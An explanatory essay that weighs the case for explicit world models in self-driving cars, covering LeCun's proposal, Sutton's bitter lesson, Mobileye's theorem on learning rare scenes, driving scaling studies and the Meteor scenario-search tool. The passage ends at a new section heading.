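# Rare driving situations and the case for explicit world models in self-driving cars

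## The argument and the terms it rests on

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in traffic without help from a human driver. Most driving is routine, and recordings of it are plentiful. Rare situations are harder because few recordings of them exist, and researchers disagree about what a car needs to handle them. Some think it needs an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the scene will develop and how each action the car might take would change it. Others expect one large network to learn whatever prediction driving requires, given enough data and computing power.

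Suppose a car is following a pickup truck on a motorway, and a sofa on the truck, held by a single strap, begins to shift. An attentive driver notices the movement and eases off the accelerator before the sofa falls. When it slides off, she has perhaps two seconds to react. She has never seen a sofa fall from a truck, yet she expects it to hit the road still moving forwards, tumble, and come to rest somewhere in her lane. She also knows that the car behind may run into her if she brakes as hard as she can, and that she could hit another vehicle if she swerves without looking. So she brakes firmly, checks her mirror and changes lane only if the next one is empty. Many drivers would do worse, but the case for explicit world models starts from the abilities of those who respond well.

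### Terms

A few common situations, such as following a car or stopping at a light, fill almost all the hours that people spend on the road. A great many others each occur rarely, such as a sofa in the road, a horse on a slip road, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail, and each one an edge case or corner case. Each adds little to the danger of driving, but together they may account for a large share of it.

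A rare situation is not necessarily new to a self-driving system. A company with thousands of cars may well have recorded furniture on the road dozens of times. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a system learned from, so that the training gives no direct guide to the right response. How unlike it is depends on how the system represents the scene. Every scene would count as new if compared pixel by pixel, since no two are identical. But a system that represents a sofa on the road as a large object blocking the lane can reuse what it learned from boxes and burst tyres. Much of the dispute over learned driving is about how general a network's internal representations become during training.

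Modular driving systems divide the work among separate components. A perception component finds the road, vehicles and people, a prediction component estimates where the vehicles and people will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers write or train each component separately and add rules for special cases. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, described one such system in an undated podcast clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun on Autonomous Driving*. At the time, Waymo was running its driverless taxis in a limited part of Phoenix with wide roads and good weather. It fitted the cars with costly laser sensors and mapped the whole area in three dimensions, so the perception component had to deal only with what the map lacked, such as moving objects and roadworks.

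End-to-end learning replaces the hand-built stages with one network trained to go from sensor data to driving actions. A common starting point is imitation learning, in which the network receives recordings of human driving and training adjusts it in many small steps until its actions match the drivers'. This procedure doesn't explicitly teach the network to recognize danger or predict the future. If a driver slowed because a sofa was wobbling in the pickup truck ahead, the network receives only the images and the slowing. It may learn to connect the slowing with the wobbling sofa, or it may learn to slow behind all pickup trucks.

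LeCun gives a compact definition of a world model in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google. Given the state of the world at one moment and an action under consideration, the model predicts the state at the next moment. In symbols,

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

where s[t] describes the scene at time t, a[t] is the action and Pred is the predictor. For the car behind the truck, s[t] might hold the positions and speeds of the sofa, the truck and the neighbouring cars, and a[t] might be "brake hard". Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a forecast several steps long. Some models have no action term and predict only how a scene will develop by itself. A planner needs the version with actions, since it has to compare braking with swerving.

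A world model's predictions can leave out details. In a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun said that a car should predict the paths of other cars and of a child running after a ball, but that predicting leaves in the wind or ripples on a roadside pond would be wasted effort. He therefore wants the model to predict an abstract description of the scene instead of the next video image. Others also use "world model" for simulators and video generators.

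A world model is explicit when it exists as a separate part that a planner can query before the car acts. An engineer can pass it the action "swerve left" and read off the predicted scene. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge inside a network that has no separate part for it. A network that steers well around moving objects may carry an estimate of their future positions in its internal activity, because the estimate helps it match the human driver's actions. Explicit world models can be built by hand or learned entirely from data.

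### Five premises

With these terms, the argument for explicit world models comes to five premises, each of which evidence could overturn.

1. Rare situations account for most of the danger that remains once a car can handle routine traffic. Crash records could refute this by showing that self-driving cars do most of their harm in ordinary traffic, for example by misjudging gaps at junctions.
2. Examples cannot cover the rare situations, because there are too many kinds of them. The premise would lose its force if learned systems, as their data grew, also became steadily better at situations absent from the data, or if simulation could supply the missing examples.
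3. People cope with rare situations because they notice what is odd, feel danger and predict what will happen next. Experiments could refute this by showing that people handle rare hazards badly, or that the successful ones rely on something simpler, such as braking for any obstacle.
4. Present learned driving systems lack these abilities. One well-documented counterexample would be enough, provided that researchers found signals for oddness, danger or future motion inside the network and showed that its driving depends on them.
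5. An explicit world model would supply the abilities. This fails if explicit models predict badly in the very scenes for which the car needs them, because they too learned from data in which those scenes are missing.

Together, the premises support the conclusion that an explicit world model would help self-driving cars. The stronger conclusion, that the cars need one, also requires the assumption that nothing else would work. A larger network might work, as might a language model that reasons about the scene or a staff member who advises the car from a control room. Prediction also doesn't provide all the listed abilities. A world model can forecast the sofa's path, and the gap between forecast and observation can serve as a measure of surprise, but another part of the system has to mark a collision as bad.

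### Data, reliability and reasoning

The premises come from writers who do not agree on all of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues most plainly that training examples cannot cover every situation. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023), he argued that more complicated domains contain more unanticipated outliers, and that nobody can list all the strange things that happen on a road. He wrote that machine learning works when the test resembles the training, and that for a car the test is the real world. In his example, a person who knows little about parades sees a crowd in the street and decides to stop and wait. A car might fail to recognise the crowd, because a mass of people does not fit what it has stored about individual pedestrians. Marcus concluded that a driverless car's safety depended too much on what happened to be in its data and too little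 on reasoning. He called for new methods but did not say that they should include a world model.

Marcus's evidence came from San Francisco in August 2023, days after California's regulator had allowed Waymo and Cruise to run taxis across the city around the clock. One car got stuck in concrete, and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. The car in concrete is a fair example of an edge case, but the stalled cars are a weaker one because they stopped after losing a connection, not because the scene was unfamiliar. Both incidents are now dated, as is his statement that every self-driving vehicle on public roads still had a safety driver on board or a person monitoring it remotely.

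Marcus's essay also contains a little evidence against his pessimism. In a 2016 interview that the essay reprints, he named snow and rain among the conditions driverless cars could not handle, but in 2023 he added that they were no longer so much of a problem. Situations can leave the long tail as engineers gather data on them. Marcus replies that there is always something new. That is surely true, but a car's safety depends on how often something new turns up and how badly the car then behaves, and anecdotes cannot establish either.

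A separate difficulty is that researchers usually judge a learned system by its average performance on a set of test examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best systems get about 99.9% right, and a test set of 10,000 images is too small to measure much finer differences. Driving requires far greater reliability. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, and if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal outcome in ten billion decisions. Individual decisions do not need to be that accurate, since a driver who misjudges a gap can often correct the mistake a moment later. Still, failures this rare hardly change an average, so a system can score very well on recorded driving and be unsafe. In 2022, this was one possible explanation for why self-driving cars had fallen so far behind their promised dates while image and text generators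 were improving quickly. It is a reason to care about rare failures, but not to prefer one design of car over another.

### LeCun's proposal

Most of the psychology in the argument comes from LeCun. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the best learning systems of the time were still far from human reliability after enormous amounts of recorded expert driving, millions of simulated trials and hundreds of hand-written behaviours. In an earlier interview (*Yann LeCun*, in *Architects of Intelligence*), he said that a person could learn in 15 hours without crashing, while a car that learned by reinforcement, from rewards and penalties for the actions it tried, would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times.

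LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a world model at the first lesson. She knows from everyday physics, without having to try it, that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from his employer at the time, adds the example of a young driver who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery.

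The 20 hours of practice leave out the years a learner has already spent looking at the world, as LeCun himself insists. In *World Models*, a set of lecture slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. The fair comparison is between a learner with years of general experience and a network that has little besides driving data. This comparison supports teaching machines about the world in general before teaching them to drive, but it does not show that the resulting knowledge must sit in a separate component. A single network could gain the same head start from training on large amounts of video. A driverless taxi also has to meet a higher standard of safety than a learner with 20 hours of practice.

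LeCun proposed an architecture with six separate modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the scene. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what may follow, including several possible futures when the outcome is uncertain (the sofa may tumble left or right). The actor proposes sequences of actions. The cost module assigns each state, real or predicted, a single number for how bad it is. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action or a setting would change the cost and use the result to improve its plans or its training.

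The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a built-in signal that marks some states as bad. Designers fix it in advance, and training cannot alter it. TC is the critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. For a robot, LeCun includes "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears" among the intrinsic terms, with excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves as examples. He compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure with a role in fear. A car built this way would presumably have a term for collisions and near misses.

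LeCun describes two ways the modules can work together. In Mode-1, the system goes straight from perception to action, as a practised driver does on an empty road. In Mode-2, it tries out actions in the world model and picks a sequence with a low predicted cost. Mode-2 is slow and occupies the system's only world model, so LeCun proposes training Mode-1 to reproduce its results, which turns skills that once needed planning into reactions. Even in his design, therefore, the system can handle familiar driving without using the world model, and the case for having one rests on unfamiliar situations.

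In his paper, LeCun gives less attention to noticing and fear than to prediction. He suggests that animals reject interpretations of a scene that conflict with their world model, and pay special attention to ambiguous sights because these may signal danger. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on learned driving, gives a similar account of how people are thought to learn, in which they predict, notice where the prediction fails and revise their model. LeCun calls his paper a position paper and offers his account as a hypothesis. He does not claim to have shown that fear makes human drivers safer.

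LeCun (2026) still uses the teenager as evidence that imitation falls short. In *World Models*, a June 2026 talk at ETH Zürich, he said that companies with millions of hours of driving data could not get a machine to drive as reliably as a person just by imitating people. If they could, he argued, Level 5 cars would exist. Level 5 is the top of the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale, and a passage that the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes on his blog describes it as travel on any road at any time without human intervention. A taxi that never leaves one city fails that test however safely it drives, so the absence of Level 5 cars is weak evidence of how well learned systems cope with the rare situations they do meet.

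### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a very different lesson from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that make use of growing computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded in the same way 20 years later, using search and self-play instead of human strategy. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less human knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and simple shapes, which deep networks later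 made obsolete.

Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Built-in knowledge helps at first and gratifies the researcher, but later its benefits level off and it gets in the way, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long ...". He adds that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself.

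Sutton's essay does not discuss cars, but its argument applies directly to them. Separate components for noticing, fear and prediction closely resemble a designer's picture of the human mind. If the pattern holds, such components will help for some years, and then a simpler network trained on more data will outperform them. That network would still need to anticipate where a sofa is going, but it would learn to do so in training because driving well requires it. Nobody would have to decide in advance which part of the network should do this.

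LeCun accepts much of this history. In the ZDNET interview he said that networks trained from end to end had replaced hand-made features in vision and speech, a change he had long argued for. He added that a system which learns everything still needs the right architecture. Sutton leaves some room for that view, since he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which assumes that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The open question between them is whether dividing a system into world model, cost and actor is a similarly light assumption, which leaves the content to learning, or a heavier one that will be replaced as hand-made edge detectors were.

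Sutton's examples do not all count against explicit world models. A chess program searches by applying the rules of chess, which determine exactly what position follows each move. The rules are a perfect world model, and the program uses it millions of times before acting. Nobody has rules that predict traffic this exactly. The speech and vision examples are closer to end-to-end driving, but researchers in those fields mostly measured average accuracy, and errors such as a misheard word are rarely fatal. Cheaper computing also does not make rare events on the road more frequent. Simulation can use computing power to generate more examples of them, but a simulator already contains somebody's model of how a scene develops.

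LeCun also conceded to ZDNET in 2022 that Level 5 cars without common sense were entirely possible, but said that companies would have to "engineer the hell out of it" by mapping the world, writing special behaviour for corner cases and collecting data on every strange situation they could find. He said that this approach was already winning and expected it to win in the short term, though he thought the cars would remain somewhat brittle. In an October 2024 talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that existing vehicles "cheat". At ETH Zürich he called driverless taxis very heavily engineered and said that enough effort can solve any single task, including driving.

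These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-driving needs an explicit world model. LeCun instead argues that machines which understand how the world works would learn to drive with far less data and fail less often in strange conditions. A safe driverless taxi would not refute this argument. It would be harder to defend if such taxis spread to new cities with little extra mapping and few new rules, and handled situations there that nobody had prepared them for.

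## Why rare situations are learned slowly from driving data

The case for explicit world models depends partly on the claim that examples cannot cover rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give a mathematical version of this claim in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They argue that a network trained on ordinary driving data learns rare cases even more slowly than their rarity alone would suggest, because many situations allow several good responses while a recording shows only one, and because the situations that most test a driver hardly ever occur.

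Both men work for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology and has a commercial interest in their conclusion. On the day the essay appeared, Mobileye announced two tools for dealing with rare situations. In the announcement, *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the company presents end-to-end networks as components of a larger system and warns of diminishing returns from simply adding data and computing power. A carmaker who accepts that warning has a reason to buy Mobileye's alternative. But the essay includes its derivation, so readers can check the argument.

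### Signal and noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse an artificial problem simple enough to work through on paper. A small network receives d numbers describing a scene and chooses between two labels, which could stand for passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Nine in ten scenes are slight variations of one common scene. Both labels are equally correct in these scenes, so the recordings show one or the other at random. The remaining tenth consists of a great many rare scenes, each with a single correct label.

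The network learns by stochastic gradient descent. At each step it receives one example, and the training procedure shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that makes the recorded label more likely. The aim is to find T, the number of steps the network needs before it gets a particular rare scene right.

A rare scene with probability p turns up about pT times in T steps. Its label never changes, so every appearance shifts the relevant weights the same way, and the shifts add up:

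signal ≈ pT

The common scene produces noise. Even when the network correctly gives both labels equal odds, each example pulls it towards whichever label the driver happened to choose, and a later example may pull it back. The pulls average zero but do not cancel exactly, just as T tosses of a coin typically leave heads ahead or behind by around √T. Each pull also spreads over d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it lands on the direction that matters for the rare scene:

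noise ≈ √(T/d)

Dividing one by the other gives

signal / noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network can learn the scene reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly

T ≈ 1/(d p²)

steps. Suppose that a sofa on the road has a probability of one in a million and that d is 1,000. The network then needs a billion steps, during which it sees the sofa 1,000 times. For a scene ten times rarer it needs 100 billion steps and 10,000 sightings. The rarer scene takes longer to turn up, and the network also has to see it more often, because more noise builds up between sightings.

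To get from one scene to the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare scenes follow Zipf's law. If they are ranked from most to least common, the probability of the scene at rank i is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the probability in very rare scenes. A network that has learned every scene up to rank i still fails on the later ones, and their combined probability is its error:

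ε ≈ i^(1−β)

Solving for i and substituting it into Zipf's law gives the probability of the scene the network has to learn next, p ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into the formula for T gives

T ≈ 1/(d ε^(2β/(β−1)))

or, the other way round, an error that falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

When β = 2, the error falls as T^(−1/4), so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 100^4, or 100 million, times as many steps. When β = 1.25, the error falls as T^(−1/10), and the same reduction takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as many steps. This multiple grows without limit as β approaches 1.

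The heavy tail would slow learning even without the noise. A learner that needed to see each scene only once would need about 1/p steps instead of 1/(d p²). To cut its error a hundredfold, it would need 10,000 times as many steps with β = 2 and 10 billion times as many with β = 1.25. The noise from the ambiguity of ordinary driving squares these factors.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reached a similar result by a more general route. They divide the training data into normal events and rare, safety-critical ones, and compare two ways of estimating the gradient, the direction in which training should move the weights. One estimate averages over all the data, while the other counts only the rare events and sets the rest to zero. They assume that the normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so both estimates are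 right on average. If the typical size of a contribution is also the same for normal and rare events, then

variance using all data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using rare events only

where ρ is the share of rare events in the data. When one event in a million is safety-critical, the estimate from all the data is at least a million times as variable. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they define rarity as −log10 ρ, which is 6 for one in a million. In terms of the probability itself, the variance grows as 1/ρ.

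Liu and Feng's theorem agrees with the Mobileye formula. As the rare events become rarer, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to ρ while the noise stays about the same, so the number of examples needed to detect the gradient grows as 1/ρ². For Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, everything depends on how heavy the long tail is, but Liu and Feng consider the shape of the distribution inessential and blame rarity itself, combined with the enormous number of variables in a traffic scene.

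Liu and Feng add that a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations, so it collects less of the data it needs to improve further. They also write that existing perception methods for unbalanced data can usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, whereas safety-critical driving often involves ratios above a million to 1.

### Whether common scenes teach anything about rare ones

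Both results assume that data from ordinary driving doesn't help a system learn to handle rare situations. Liu and Feng do so directly by setting the average contribution of normal events to zero. They justify this with a task from their earlier work, in which they trained simulated vehicles to behave dangerously in order to test a self-driving car. Uneventful traffic contains little information about how to cut someone off. The assumption seems less natural for a car learning to drive, since braking for a queue of traffic has much in common with braking for a sofa in the road.

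In the Mobileye construction, the labels of the rare scenes are arbitrary. Mobileye suggests choosing them independently at random, so the label of one scene gives no information about the label of another. A network trained there could learn the right response to a box, a burst tyre and a sofa and still have no basis for guessing the response to a mattress. No other learner, including a person, could do better without seeing the mattress. The construction shows how slow learning can be when rare scenes have nothing in common with each other or with ordinary driving, but whether real rare scenes are like that is disputed.

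Some evidence suggests that real scenes do share structure. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that networks trained on enough varied data could handle new combinations of scenes and actions. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 Waymo study, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained networks to predict the movements of other road users. The networks also predicted the recording car's movements reasonably well, although these had been left out of the training. Ten miles of data on other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by the recording car. However, all of that study's recordings came from Waymo's own cars, and neither finding concerns kinds of serious hazard that were missing from the data.

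Shared structure can also mislead a network. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that many edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, so the car should stop, let her cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car has to wait until he turns the sign to "slow". A network that treated this as an ordinary stop sign would set off too early. What the network learned from ordinary scenes helps here only if it has also learned why the sign means what it does.

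The Mobileye derivation also has a more technical gap. Its appendix describes a set of weights that solves the problem, in which each hidden neuron responds to one group of rare scenes and outputs zero for the common scene. A neuron of this type passes no correction back to its weights while its output is zero, so once the network comes close to this solution, the common scene stops disturbing what it has learned about the rare ones. The noise estimate applies earlier in training, when the neurons still respond to everything, and the derivation does not show how long that phase lasts. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), a companion essay, calls the proof rigorous, but this part of it is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

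If d is larger than 1/p, the formula gives fewer steps than it takes for the scene to appear even once, and noise is no longer the obstacle. One conjecture in the paper is that real networks do worse than its simple one because noise compounds across their many layers. But depth could also help, because it lets a network build more general representations, which many rare scenes can share.

### The Chinchilla exponents

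Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with measurements from language models. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as a power of the amount of training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a 2022 language model, and give its exponent as less than 0.1. Their formula gives exactly 0.1 when β = 1.25, and they treat the match as a sign that the theory explains what happens in practice.

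The Chinchilla paper gives a larger number. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), its researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted the equation

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 1.69 is a floor, an estimate of how unpredictable text would remain even for a perfect model. The exponent for data is therefore 0.28.

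*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found exponents below 0.1, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, using equations without a floor. These results conflict less with the Chinchilla results than they seem to, because the smaller exponents describe the total loss, while the larger ones describe only the part above the floor. On the Chinchilla equation, the loss of a very large model falls from 2.93 to 2.34 as its training text grows from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. A curve without a floor through the same two points has an exponent of just under 0.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the different values to the different forms of the equations.

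The error in the Mobileye theorem is the share of scenes that the network has not yet learned. This error can fall to zero, so it should be compared with the larger Chinchilla exponent, 0.28. At that exponent, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, instead of the 10^20 times that the essay gives. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that lowering the loss from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) would take 10^40 times as much data and as many parameters, and call this a wall. With an exponent of 0.28, the same reduction would take about 2 × 10^14 times as much data. To match that exponent, the theorem would need β ≈ 2.3, which means a much lighter tail than β = 1.25, the value behind its most alarming figures.

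The figure of 0.28 is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published equation describes the reconstructed data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of equation, with the two exponents set equal, to results from another collection of text and obtained 0.35. With that exponent, a hundredfold cut takes about 500,000 times as much data.

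The essays also exaggerate the contrast with classical learning theory. They give the classical rate as T^(−1), at which reducing error a hundredfold takes 100 times as much data. Some problems allow this rate, but the Chinchilla paper uses D^(−1/2) as the benchmark for training of this kind, and at that rate the same reduction takes 10,000 times as much data.

Slow scaling in language models may have another cause. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponents from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the scaling of models trained for the study on two sets of text. The slow improvement of language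 models is therefore weak evidence for the Mobileye explanation in particular.

The corrected figures are still discouraging, because no company can collect millions of times more driving data than it already has. But the figures come from predicting text, and a car's rate of serious mistakes may follow a different curve.

### Scaling measured on driving data

Researchers have also measured scaling on driving itself. In the largest of these studies, from Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each network received a description of the road, traffic lights and moving objects over five seconds and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The loss fell as a power law in training compute, and the fit improved considerably when the researchers added a constant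 floor to the loss.

They also worked out how network size and the amount of training data should grow with compute. The ideal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the ideal number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44. With the same compute, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more data. The researchers suggest this may be because a network has to train on a lot of routine driving to learn the less common manoeuvres. They did not test this explanation, which would fit the theory that ordinary data dilute the useful signal.

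Predicting recorded movements is an open-loop test, in which the network's mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator and has to deal with the results of its own actions. The number of 30-second scenarios that Waymo's networks failed in simulation fell steadily with more training, again towards a constant. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the count mixes dangerous errors with harmless differences in pace. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of training amounts to establish a power law for driving performance. They do not know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or a limitation of their study, such as overlapping examples or the sparse description of each scene.

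*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chip company Nvidia, examines a system closer to the end-to-end ones that Mobileye criticises. Its network proposes a three-second path from camera images and was trained on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours. As the data grew, the distance between the end of the proposed path and the point the human driver reached fell towards a floor, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.4. Lane keeping, which made up 91.8% of the data, improved with an exponent of 0.41. Lane changes, at 3% of the data, improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.35. This difference would be expected if rarity slows learning, though changing lanes is also harder than staying in one.

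| Exponent | Origin | Extra data for a hundredfold cut in error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classical rate according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 100 times |
| 0.5 | Benchmark in the Chinchilla paper | 10,000 times |
| 0.40 | Driving paths, Naumann and colleagues | about 110,000 times |
| 0.28 | Text, Chinchilla equation | about 14 million times |
| 0.25 | Mobileye theorem, β = 2 | 100 million times |
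| 0.10 | Mobileye theorem, β = 1.25 | 10^20 times |

From their fitted curve, the Nvidia team estimated that reducing the error of the 8,192-hour network by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and reducing it by 5% would take about 273,000. The curve's floor, the error that would remain however much data was added, explains most of these figures, so they support Mobileye less strongly than they seem to. On the curve, the floor made up about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours, so a 5% cut meant removing three quarters of the error that more data could remove. Part of the floor may be harmless, since a path can differ from the human driver's and be just as safe.

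A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, and for lane changes it needed 78% less data. How much data a network needs for an uncommon manoeuvre therefore depends on the network as well as on how often the manoeuvre occurs.

The closed-loop results were worse. On two simulated motorways with little traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images helped. The researchers partly blame a known weakness of imitation learning. A small error takes the car into a position that the human drivers never got into, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover from it, even in situations as ordinary as these.

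Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit to imitation in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. Their imitating network's performance in a simulator levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning on no more than 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions and left the road less often. Results on imitation alone are therefore weak evidence about end-to-end learning in general, because a network that practises in a simulator can also go directly from observations to actions.

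These studies support the claim that simply recording more human driving brings diminishing returns, but they do not settle whether the Mobileye theorem describes real driving. Settling that would require measuring how performance on rare hazards changes as the amount of ordinary driving data grows. The Waymo and Nvidia studies report only averages over many scenarios or over common manoeuvres, which reveal little about rare hazards.

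### Scenario boosting and Meteor

*Driving The Long Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, lists several existing ways to strengthen a weak training signal. Engineers can train the network to label objects and maps as well as to choose a path, start from a network that has already learned from general images, search recordings for rare events, or generate scenes in a simulator. The list also includes world models, because predicting a scene gives the network much more to learn from than the driver's single action does. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues for adding world modelling to a driving network's training for the same reason. On this reasoning, a world model helps by providing training signals, even if the car does not consult it while driving.

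The two authors' own proposal changes what training tries to minimize. Training normally minimizes the average loss:

L_average(θ) = E_{(x,y)~D} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a scene, y is the right answer and f_θ(x) is the network's answer. The loss ℓ measures how wrong that answer is, and E is the average over the driving data D. One example of a rare scene is a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If the scene has a probability of one in ten million, getting it wrong every time adds only about one ten-millionth of that scene's loss to the average, so training does almost nothing to correct the mistake.

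Boosting, an older method in machine learning, concentrates on the examples a system gets wrong. In its extreme form it minimizes the largest loss on any single example. Driving data contain mislabelled images and freak events, however, and a system trained in this way could end up devoting its effort to an error in the labels. The method also cannot reach beyond the examples in the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore take the worst case over named scenarios instead, and average within each one:

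L_scenario(θ) = max_{s∈S} E_{(x,y)~G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

S is a set of scenarios that someone can describe in words, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and G(s) supplies many variations of scenario s. A mistake that persists across these variations affects the average over them even if the scenario is rare, while a single bad label has little effect. The paper's term for this is scenario boosting.

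The theorem shows why raising a rare scenario's share of the training data might work. If engineers raise it from one in a million to one in a hundred, p grows 10,000-fold, and the number of steps needed to overcome the noise falls by a factor of 100 million. The gain depends on having enough different examples, since repeating one recording would mostly teach the network that recording.

Mobileye's AI agent, Meteor, searches for the scenarios in an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it on properties such as visibility and rarity. Meteor examines cases where the current system failed and proposes a cause. In the paper's example, it suggests that a pedestrian detector depends too much on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so gives too little weight to people who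 are partly hidden.

Meteor then writes search queries for more cases of the same kind, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It retrieves the matching scenes, selects the most informative ones and runs the current system on them. If the loss on these scenes is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training. Otherwise it treats the original failure as a one-off. When there are too few recordings, a companion tool called Genario generates artificial ones.

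Mobileye published no performance figures with the launch. The product announcement mostly describes what the tools are designed to do, and neither it nor the two essays report how many failure classes Meteor found, how often its explanations were right, or whether retraining reduced errors on new examples.

Meteor's design also has limits. It starts from failures in the training set, so it can search for situations similar to a recorded mistake but not for a hazard that nobody has recorded. The vision-language model has to recognise the relevant feature, and a failure that depends on a subtle combination of speeds and distances may be hard to name. A broad category like "motorcyclist facing traffic" could hide a failure that occurs only at night, while very narrow categories bring back the problem of single bad examples. The formula does not account for how often a scenario occurs, so the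 engineers have to decide which scenarios to include in S. Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an early version of their article, warns that crash data alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe that the long tail, though huge, can be listed with the right tools. Koopman, like Marcus, thinks nobody can list every case. He says local customs and ordinary objects combine in too many ways. Engineers can make a car safer without a complete list, and Koopman agrees that they only need to catch enough cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

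The evidence on whether targeted training works is mixed. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that a small amount of extra long-tail data could considerably improve performance in the corresponding scenarios. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to correct because engineers cannot easily tell which data would change it, though he calls this speculation. Stopping for a school bus is a scenario that is easy to identify and find in recordings, so the failure, whatever its cause, shows that identifying a scenario does not guarantee a fix.

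## How human drivers notice the unexpected

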